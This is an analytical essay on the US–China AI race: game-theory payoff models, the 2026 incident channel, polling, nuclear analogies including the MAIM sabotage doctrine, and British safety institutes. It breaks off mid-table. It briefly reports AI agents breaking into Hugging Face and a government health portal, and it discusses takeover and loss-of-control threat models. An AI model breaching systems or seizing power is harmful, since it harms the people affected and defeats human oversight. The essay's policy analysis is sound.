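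Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning and later worked on the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race a "dangerous fiction". He means the story that the two superpowers are sprinting towards a technology that will let the winner dominate the loser, which is narrower than the story this defender tells. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports his finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the visible evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supports that narrower story. He considers it dangerous because people who believe it may make it come true.

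The defender and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be largely right. The two countries compete over chips, exports and weapons, but there is little sign that the Chinese state is sprinting to AGI. The case for keeping advanced chips out of Chinese weapons still stands, while the argument for dropping safety measures because Beijing is about to reach AGI loses its main support.

### The finish line and the prize

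Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", because economic growth has no end point. They think a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible finish line for AI. Without such an advantage, the country that falls behind can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes sense only if the race has an end point.

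Even if there is such a moment, the danger may not end there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI system with the wrong goals could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient system to do the same. A state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A series of rapid disruptions could bring down social institutions, or people could gradually hand over control to machines because their competitors were doing so. Learning to make AI do what its designers intend would directly address only the first of these, and the other four could still happen years after somebody "won".

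Whether the winner would dominate depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Domination might require a country to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, whereas people who fear a decisive advantage seem to assume that at some level a one-step lead is enough. Rivals have several ways to prevent a large gap. They can steal the leader's model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. They can train their own systems on the answers the leader's model gives to customers. If desperate, they can sabotage or bomb a data centre, and some strategists would turn that threat into a system of deterrence like the nuclear one.

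The best counterargument is that AI may speed up AI research. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of systems would help build the next, and a lead of a few months could grow into a gap of many levels before anyone stole the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that development at that speed would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the result, in which case no country would have an advantage. That risk makes an advantage less likely but does not rule it out.

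Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. By June 2026, however, American companies had regained some of their advantage, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. He cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and American companies' greater access to money and computing power. Leads in AI have so far been real but short. People still disagree about whether a short lead at the right moment would be enough, and test scores from ordinary years are little evidence either way.

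### Whether safety rules cost the lead

In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The order would have created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models 90 days before release. About two weeks later he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

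Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it rests on three premises, all of which he rejects: that a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the lead helps national security more than the loss of safeguards hurts it. For example, a government that stops checking whether models can help people design biological weapons makes its own citizens less safe, regardless of which country is ahead.

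China provides the most direct evidence on whether rules slow companies down. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, developers must register their models and ask them thousands of questions on sensitive subjects before release. A model must give "correct" answers at least 90 per cent of the time. At first, some companies waited months for approval and others abandoned generative AI. Over the same four years, China largely caught up with the United States.

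Sheehan does not think the rules caused this. He gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power, and to the way Chinese regulators issued narrow rules and revised them often. His evidence refutes the claim that a heavily regulated country must fall behind, but it does not rule out some delay, and a delay of several months could matter a great deal if the lead is also measured in months. The American order, however, involved voluntary tests lasting 30 days, so concern about delay is not a sufficient argument against it.

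Abiri also claims that good regulation can speed up innovation, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which are a doubtful guide to AI. In the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title, each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the other, so both end up less safe and neither gains on the other. Sheehan's account does not fit the word "mutually" very well, because China was adding rules while American politicians cited China as a reason to avoid them.

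### A game with two players

The argument for racing often treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the payoffs below, with the American payoff first in each cell. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | China restrains | China races |
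|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States should therefore race in either case, and so should China. Both then get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back.

Suppose racing could also lead to a catastrophe that would hurt both countries equally, whoever caused it. Its probability, chosen only for illustration, is zero if both hold back, 10 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. Each country would lose 15 on the same scale, so the numbers now have to be read as amounts. Each country's expected loss is then 1.5 when one races and 3 when both do.

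| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, getting 3 rather than 2.5. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, getting −1 rather than −1.5. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither country gains by breaking it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

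With these probabilities, the game depends on how large the loss from a catastrophe would be. If the loss is below 10, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Between 10 and 20, it is a game of trust. Above 20, each country should hold back even if the other races, because the danger added by its own racing outweighs the disadvantage it would avoid.

The advice for a government depends on which game describes its situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone can punish the country that breaks it, so a government should focus on speed or enforcement. In a game of trust, a government gains a lot from inspections and other ways of showing that it is holding back. People who speak of a race usually count only the prize, while people who speak of a shared danger also count the expected loss, but neither framing establishes how large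 that loss is.

Whether the risk of catastrophe changes a country's incentive to race depends on which payoff it lowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first reduce the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, to reflect its dangers. This makes the race worse but leaves each country with the same reasons to join it. They then reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint becomes properly stable only if the payoff from racing alone falls below 3, as it does once the lone racer bears some of the risk.

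Both countries also have to believe in the danger. If American officials rate the harm of a catastrophe at 15 and Chinese officials rate it at 5, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States will do better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is in the position of being certain that its rival will race no matter what, since each country's conduct affects the other's. They take no view on what a country in that position should do.

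### When a pause would serve both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, develops a fuller model. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, a country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, and everyone suffers a loss of C from an uncontrolled superintelligence. A country that pauses is perfectly safe, while one that races has a probability s of avoiding disaster if it wins. Roussel and colleagues use surveys of AI researchers to set s at 0.85, which means a 15 per cent risk of disaster.

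Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy, and let B = (1 − s)/σ measure how much racing improves a country's odds. The quantity σ is large when capability is a poor guide to who will win. A country gains by pausing alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1,

and it gains by pausing even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

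If two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. These are ratios of the harm from losing control to the benefit of a safe win. Below 1.6, both countries race. Between the thresholds, they are in a game of trust, and above 8.9, both pause without needing to trust each other. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that W = 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

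Unlike the simple game, the model also covers unequal rivals. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader will pause even if its rival races, because its lead is large enough to let it. The country behind will join the pause only when C is above about 3.6. Between those figures the leader pauses and the follower races, as American opponents of a pause expect China to do. Persuading the country behind therefore matters more than persuading the leader.

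These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction, so in the model, most of the disagreement comes from beliefs about the danger. But its assumptions about a "pause" are optimistic. When both countries pause, one of them still wins and the risk falls to zero, which is more like slow, perfectly safe development than a moratorium. A real ban would delay the prize as well as the danger, and each country would have to check that the other was complying.

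Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would bring a pause closer. Part of their evidence is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked that order, so the trend has not been consistent.

### How a framing can make itself true

In the game of trust, if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 15, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose both governments start with an estimate of 60 per cent, so both hold back. Politicians in each country then talk about the race until both estimates fall to 40 per cent. Both governments start racing, although the payoffs and the technology have not changed, and each can now point to the other as proof that the politicians were right. The claim that there was a race was false at first and became true because others believed it.

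Talk of a race can help bring one about only if the loss from a catastrophe would be between 10 and 20. Below 10, the two countries would race whatever anyone said about them, and above 20, no speech should persuade either to start. Critics who call the race a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore rely on the supporting claim that the danger is large enough to make restraint stable but not large enough to make it automatic. A country that trusts its rival less will race over more of this range. At a loss of 12, a country needs to be 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, so even a little hostile talk can tip it into racing.

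There is limited evidence for the mechanism. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan appeared. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark from one meeting, but it describes the step the theory depends on, in which American statements weaken Chinese advocates of restraint.

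### The dialogue of September 2026

The agreement that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in September 2026 is a better test of whether talk of a race rules out cooperation. If it did, the US government should not have been able to make the agreement after declaring a race.

The two countries had already held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit they agreed to keep discussing the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

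The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also wanted the United Nations to have a central role.

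Trump uses "super intelligence" as his word for AI in general, so the American name does not show that both governments expect machines far cleverer than people, or that they agree on the goal of the race. The Chinese name fits the view of AI as a technology for wide use. Guo's remarks about the United Nations present the talks as part of a global effort, while the American name presents them as a matter for two leading powers.

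The agreement refutes the strongest version of the self-fulfilling argument, since people can evidently believe in a race and still cooperate on safety. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary who led the preparations, had earlier written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, but he still negotiated the channel. Before the November meeting he said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also wanted them to share good practice in testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control.

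A weaker version of the race framing still holds. The terms that InfoCom lists don't limit what either country may build, and McGuire thinks they may be close to the most that current relations allow. The new chip rules came three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi asked at the summit for coordination to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump rejected any "globalist regulation".

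Recent accidents may also explain the talks better than any framing. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such break-ins were a likely reason to use the channel. In terms of the game, officials had new evidence of how large the shared danger was. A good incident channel could increase trust between the two countries, but it could also weaken the case for restraint by making a race look safer.

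### What Americans think about the race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran an experiment to test whether messages about the race change public opinion. They told all the American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a senior security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China, even if that meant giving something up.

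Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist article changed little, perhaps because all the respondents had already read that a race was beginning. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how the race framing affects people who have not yet heard it. Respondents also did not treat the two policies as opposites, since support for one was barely correlated with support for the other (−0.05 across the whole sample).

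More recent polls find broad support for American leadership in AI. In a spring 2025 survey, 72 per cent of Americans rated its importance at six or more out of ten, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). People who knew more about AI cared more about leading in it but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry has more to do with China than with AI.

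Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm in June 2026, though it asked the question differently. Of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34 per cent called it somewhat important and 22 per cent said it mattered little or not at all. The share calling it extremely or very important was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats. Asked who was ahead, 36 per cent chose China and only 12 per cent the United States, the reverse of McGuire's assessment.

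Pew and RAND both asked about leadership, but neither asked what people would give up for it. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute has a stake in that result, but it is compatible with Pew's, since a person can want the United States to lead and also want it to wait. A politician who cites the 43 per cent as support for weaker safety rules assumes a trade-off that Pew did not ask about.

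## Comparisons with nuclear weapons

The belief that one country could win a race to powerful AI raises the question of how the loser would respond. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war with each other for four decades but never fought one. Writers on AI have drawn three proposals from that history: an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state crash programme like the Manhattan Project, and a system of mutual threats like the one that restrained the two superpowers. These proposals conflict, for example because a crash programme would help one state be the first to build what an inspectorate is meant to limit.

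### Testing a historical analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May describe a quick way for officials to check an analogy before acting on it. Officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then write two lists, one of the similarities between the past case and the present one and one of the differences.

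One of Neustadt and May's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, health officials remembered the pandemic of 1918, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against a pandemic that never came. Russell Alexander, a public health expert, asked at the time what new information would make the officials change their plan, and Neustadt and May recommend asking that question.

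Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) argues that historical analogies helped to produce the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send in ground troops. Sceptics think instead that politicians choose a policy first and find a historical parallel afterwards. According to Khong, policymakers use analogies to define a situation, see what is at stake and find a response, and also to judge whether a response will work, whether it is right and what could go wrong. Lyndon Johnson's advisers used the Korean War in all these ways. Because of the comparison, they saw Vietnam as an invasion that American troops could repel, and they feared that too violent an attack on the North would bring in China. Khong thinks this explains why they chose gradual escalation over heavier bombing.

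He also found that officials picked analogies based on surface resemblance and then held on to them. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, gave his colleagues a list of differences between Korea and Vietnam, much as Neustadt and May would later advise, but it didn't change their minds. Listing differences probably works best before anyone has settled on a policy.

### An atomic agency for AI

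In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposal applies the nuclear approach of controlling a scarce input to AI. Nuclear bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, and every leading AI model so far has been trained on thousands of advanced chips. This comparison suggests registering chips and inspecting the data centres that hold them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly recommend that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, by tracking them and keeping them from terrorists and rogue states.

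In his LawAI review of metaphors, Maas observes that comparisons with the IAEA, the World Trade Organization, the climate panel IPCC or the physics laboratory CERN affect which of AI's challenges seem to need global governance and whether a new body looks feasible. For instance, someone who starts from CERN will probably think about sharing equipment before thinking about detecting violations.

Uranium and chips are alike in several ways, though their differences matter more to an inspector. Both are hard to produce, have civil and military uses, and require large, conspicuous facilities to use at large scale.

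| Enriched uranium | AI chips | Consequence for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Most reactor fuel is far below weapons grade | The same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model | They must find out what chips are doing as well as where they are |
| A sample shows how far a plant has enriched it | A chip keeps no lasting trace of past work | They need records, or monitoring while the chips run |
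| The amount a bomb requires changes slowly | Better algorithms reduce the chips a given ability requires | They must keep revising any limit |
| Nobody can copy a bomb | Anyone who steals a trained model can copy it | A full count of chips can still miss a stolen model |
| Many countries have uranium ore | A few companies make the most advanced chips | They can start counting at the factory |

Only the last difference makes the inspector's job easier. The third threatens the whole scheme, because the case for the agency depends on the claim that dangerous projects need a lot of chips. If a small cluster could produce a dangerous system, inspectors who count chips could miss it.

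AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who would have to accept inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The agency does not inspect the American or Russian arsenals. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries furthest ahead in AI, so a better precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases.

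The comparison is still useful, partly because a new AI agency could avoid mistakes the IAEA has made. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. Anyone designing an AI agency should therefore ask early on how inspectors would find undeclared data centres.

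### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In its 2024 report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount. The comparison is to a government that secretly gathered scientists and money and obtained a decisive weapon before its enemies did. The corresponding policy is for the state to fund and direct a similar effort for AGI. In Khong's terms, the analogy is especially good at making this policy look feasible, because the original project succeeded in about three years.

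Other facts about the Manhattan Project make it a less encouraging model for an AI project. The American government began it because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. The American monopoly that followed lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had developed with help from spies inside the project. An AI project would also differ by starting with an existing industry, whose companies own most of the computing power and employ most of the experts.

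Hendrycks and colleagues also object that a Manhattan Project for AI would be too big to hide, and that rivals would try to stop it before it succeeded. Germany and Japan knew little about the laboratories in New Mexico and Tennessee and could not reach them. China could watch an American AGI project grow and would have time to respond. The comparison leaves out this response, even though competition with a rival is the reason for the project.

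A Manhattan Project without the secrecy, the monopoly and the single decisive product is a lot of public money spent quickly. Advice to spend money this way can be good, but it applies equally well to AI safety research, for which people have also proposed a Manhattan Project. The phrase therefore gives no reason to spend the money on AGI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The third proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who had led the US national commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

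Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would threaten rival states' survival whether or not the leading state kept control of it, because the leading state could use it to dominate them and losing control would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to act while they can, and a leader who understands this will not try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to arise by default, but they think governments should make it more stable by explaining what they would do at each stage of a crisis, placing data centres far from cities and agreeing on inspections. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive.

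The clearest statement of the argument comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate that uses the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He sets out three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months.
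3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts the first premise at about 70 per cent and the other two at about 60 per cent each, so the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Someone who gave each premise 80 per cent would put the whole argument at 51 per cent. A six-month delay is also a modest result for a doctrine intended to prevent a monopoly.

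Delaney also distinguishes the prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow the leader down from the recommendation that governments should try to bring this about. Critics often conflate the two. A person could accept the prediction and still dread the outcome, because a standoff that fails might end in nuclear war.

The strongest reason to doubt the first premise is that a state might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a rival that had built a superintelligence. Delaney points out that states can keep the systems that control their missiles off any network, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If China could still destroy American cities after the United States built a superintelligence, China would not be helpless and would have much less reason to attack first.

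History also gives some reason to doubt the second premise. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. They accepted a hostile nuclear power because the alternative looked worse. A supporter of MAIM can answer that a Chinese bomb did not threaten to end American power, whereas a rival's superintelligence might, but this answer depends on the first premise being true.

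### Prevention and retaliation

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Under MAD, each superpower had enough protected weapons to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM is similar in that both sides know they are vulnerable, and fear keeps each from provoking the other. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, supporters of MAIM suggest that AI may follow the same path as nuclear weapons, where the destabilising pursuit of a monopoly eventually gave way to MAD. However, the American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, whereas MAIM is supposed to work before anyone has a superintelligence.

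The political scientist Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because the cold war was stable when neither side could launch a successful first strike, and MAIM makes first strikes the basis of the system. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists other features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks, including clear red lines, good visibility and a dependable ability to retaliate.

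Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely concede the difference but deny that it matters. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid. They say MAIM works by preemption and is closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not need to survive an attack and strike back, and the leading state has reason to worry about sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible.

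This answers the objections about retaliation but gives up the best evidence for the doctrine. If MAIM does not work the way MAD did, the fact that MAD kept the peace is little evidence that MAIM would. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Nuclear powers have so far carried out such attacks only against weaker states, and MAIM would require them to do so against each other.

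Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different objection, which is that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or continues until a rival wrecks it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens something worse than losing the prize, from deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that the attempt will fail. MAD relied on punishment, whereas MAIM relies mostly on denial. Denial can still deter, because a state that races and fails has also wasted what it spent. But if sabotage has a fair chance of failing and the prize is as large as Hendrycks and colleagues say, a state may decide that racing is worth the risk.

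Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is reasonable, but making the race slower and more careful is a smaller benefit than preventing it.

### How visible progress is

Preventive sabotage is tolerable only if states can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they probably can't. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and leaves no visible physical trace. Senior American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1, which had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Progress can also come suddenly and across many laboratories.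 Spies who watch a rival's project can also steal from it.

Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack, or it might miss the discovery that mattered. An example with invented numbers shows why the first error would be common. Suppose officials think a rival's superintelligence would do their country 400 units of harm, and that sabotage, including the risk of war, would do 20 whether or not it was necessary. If sabotage always works, they should attack whenever they think the project is more than 5 per cent likely to be dangerous (20 divided by 400). At that threshold, even officials who estimate the odds perfectly will attack a harmless project nineteen times out of twenty. If they expect the superintelligence to do more harm, the threshold falls and they will act on weaker evidence.

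A country with a secure nuclear deterrent can wait for clear evidence of an attack because it will still be able to respond. Under MAIM, a country that waits for clear evidence might be too late to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence. States would fear each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and the proposal at least adds inspections and regular talks. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. Their reply is weaker against Mazarr, who wants governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Officials who adopt sabotage as a doctrine and prepare for it may be quicker to use it.

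### How clear the threshold is

A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line for AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. But research can be automated gradually, so a state could take many small steps without ever crossing an obvious line. Mazarr goes further and expects superintelligence to arrive through many increments, at different times in different fields, so that no country would gain total control at any single moment. If he is right, an attack would never be both justified and still in time.

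Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about what would trigger retaliation. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by bringing down the power grid. Rivals could also use small acts of sabotage to warn a state that it had gone too far. The power grid is a rather favourable example for their argument, since a country knows when it has launched a cyberattack. A company that lets its models do slightly more of the research each month may not know that it has done anything new.

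A separate dispute is about speed. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says a key assumption is that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. They say most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines if necessary.

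### Two lessons from the cold war

Critics of MAIM also draw on nuclear history, and some recommend the opposite policy. Mazarr argues that under MAD each side felt safe because it could survive an attack. He therefore wants the United States to disperse and protect its data centres, keep up with its rivals and prepare the public for smaller AI disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the cold war and recommends making the AI industry more resilient.

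Under MAIM, strong protection is provocative because it suggests that a state is preparing to race. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Delaney points out that a government that favours MAIM might therefore stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing. Governments cannot follow this advice and also protect their systems as strongly as possible, and the choice depends mainly on whether a sudden leap to dominance is possible. If it isn't, MAIM's advice leaves valuable systems exposed to spies and criminals for very little benefit.

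Inspection is one of the few policies that make sense on either view, and it can prevent most of the pointless attacks even if inspectors make many mistakes. Suppose the officials who will attack at a 5 per cent chance of danger face 100 suspicious projects, of which 20 are dangerous. Without better information, they should attack all 100. Now suppose inspectors clear 72 of the 80 harmless projects and mistakenly clear 3 of the dangerous ones. The chance that a cleared project is dangerous is then 3 in 75, or 4 per cent, so the officials can leave it alone. Attacks on harmless projects fall from 80 to 8.

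The nuclear comparison is useful here because it leads people to ask what inspectors would count, who would admit them and how quickly they would have to raise the alarm. The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections partly on how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into a weapon. The corresponding period for AI is the time from the start of recursive self-improvement to superintelligence, which can't be estimated from nuclear history. If that period is a year, monthly inspections could still give useful warning, but if it is a week, states would have to halt dangerous advances much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes such an early halt, which would leave people free to use the safe AI they already have.

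## AI as a threat to human survival: British policy and survey experiments

Halting superintelligence early makes sense only if AI could kill or overpower everyone, which people in the field call existential risk. Framing AI as a threat to human survival draws attention to the most capable future systems and the few companies that could build them. The British government adopted this framing in 2023, within weeks of publishing a policy that hardly used it, and has changed its language again since. Britain is therefore a useful case for studying what else changes when a government changes its framing.

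### Eight weeks in 2023

On 29 March 2023 the science department published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new regulator and no new law for the time being. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, would apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The white paper gave little weight to existential risk from AGI, mentioning it only as an example of the unlikely but severe dangers that central government should monitor.

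On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

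The government committed the first large sum, £100 million, in April, before this change of language. The money went to a Foundation Model Taskforce meant to help Britain build and adopt its own large AI models. Under Ian Hogarth, the investor who became its chair in June, the taskforce concentrated on testing other developers' models for serious dangers. The survival framing redirected money that had been committed for a different reason.

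The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also mentioned bias and privacy. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, research AI safety and share its findings. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

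The March policy continued, with the same regulators applying the same five principles. The survival framing led the government to expand that policy with a new organisation, which had no legal powers. Three years later, the Institute still depended on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

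### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. But he said the Institute's work would not change.

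Kyle was mostly right. Under its old name, the Institute had already tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking. A few months after the change, it began funding research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. That research has little to do with fraud. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its featured work included a study of how chatbots persuade people. The table separates changes in remit and resources from changes of name.

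| Step | Remit | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, March 2023 | Existing regulators apply five principles | No new body |
| Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023 | Help Britain build and adopt large models | £100 million; in June the department had one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI |
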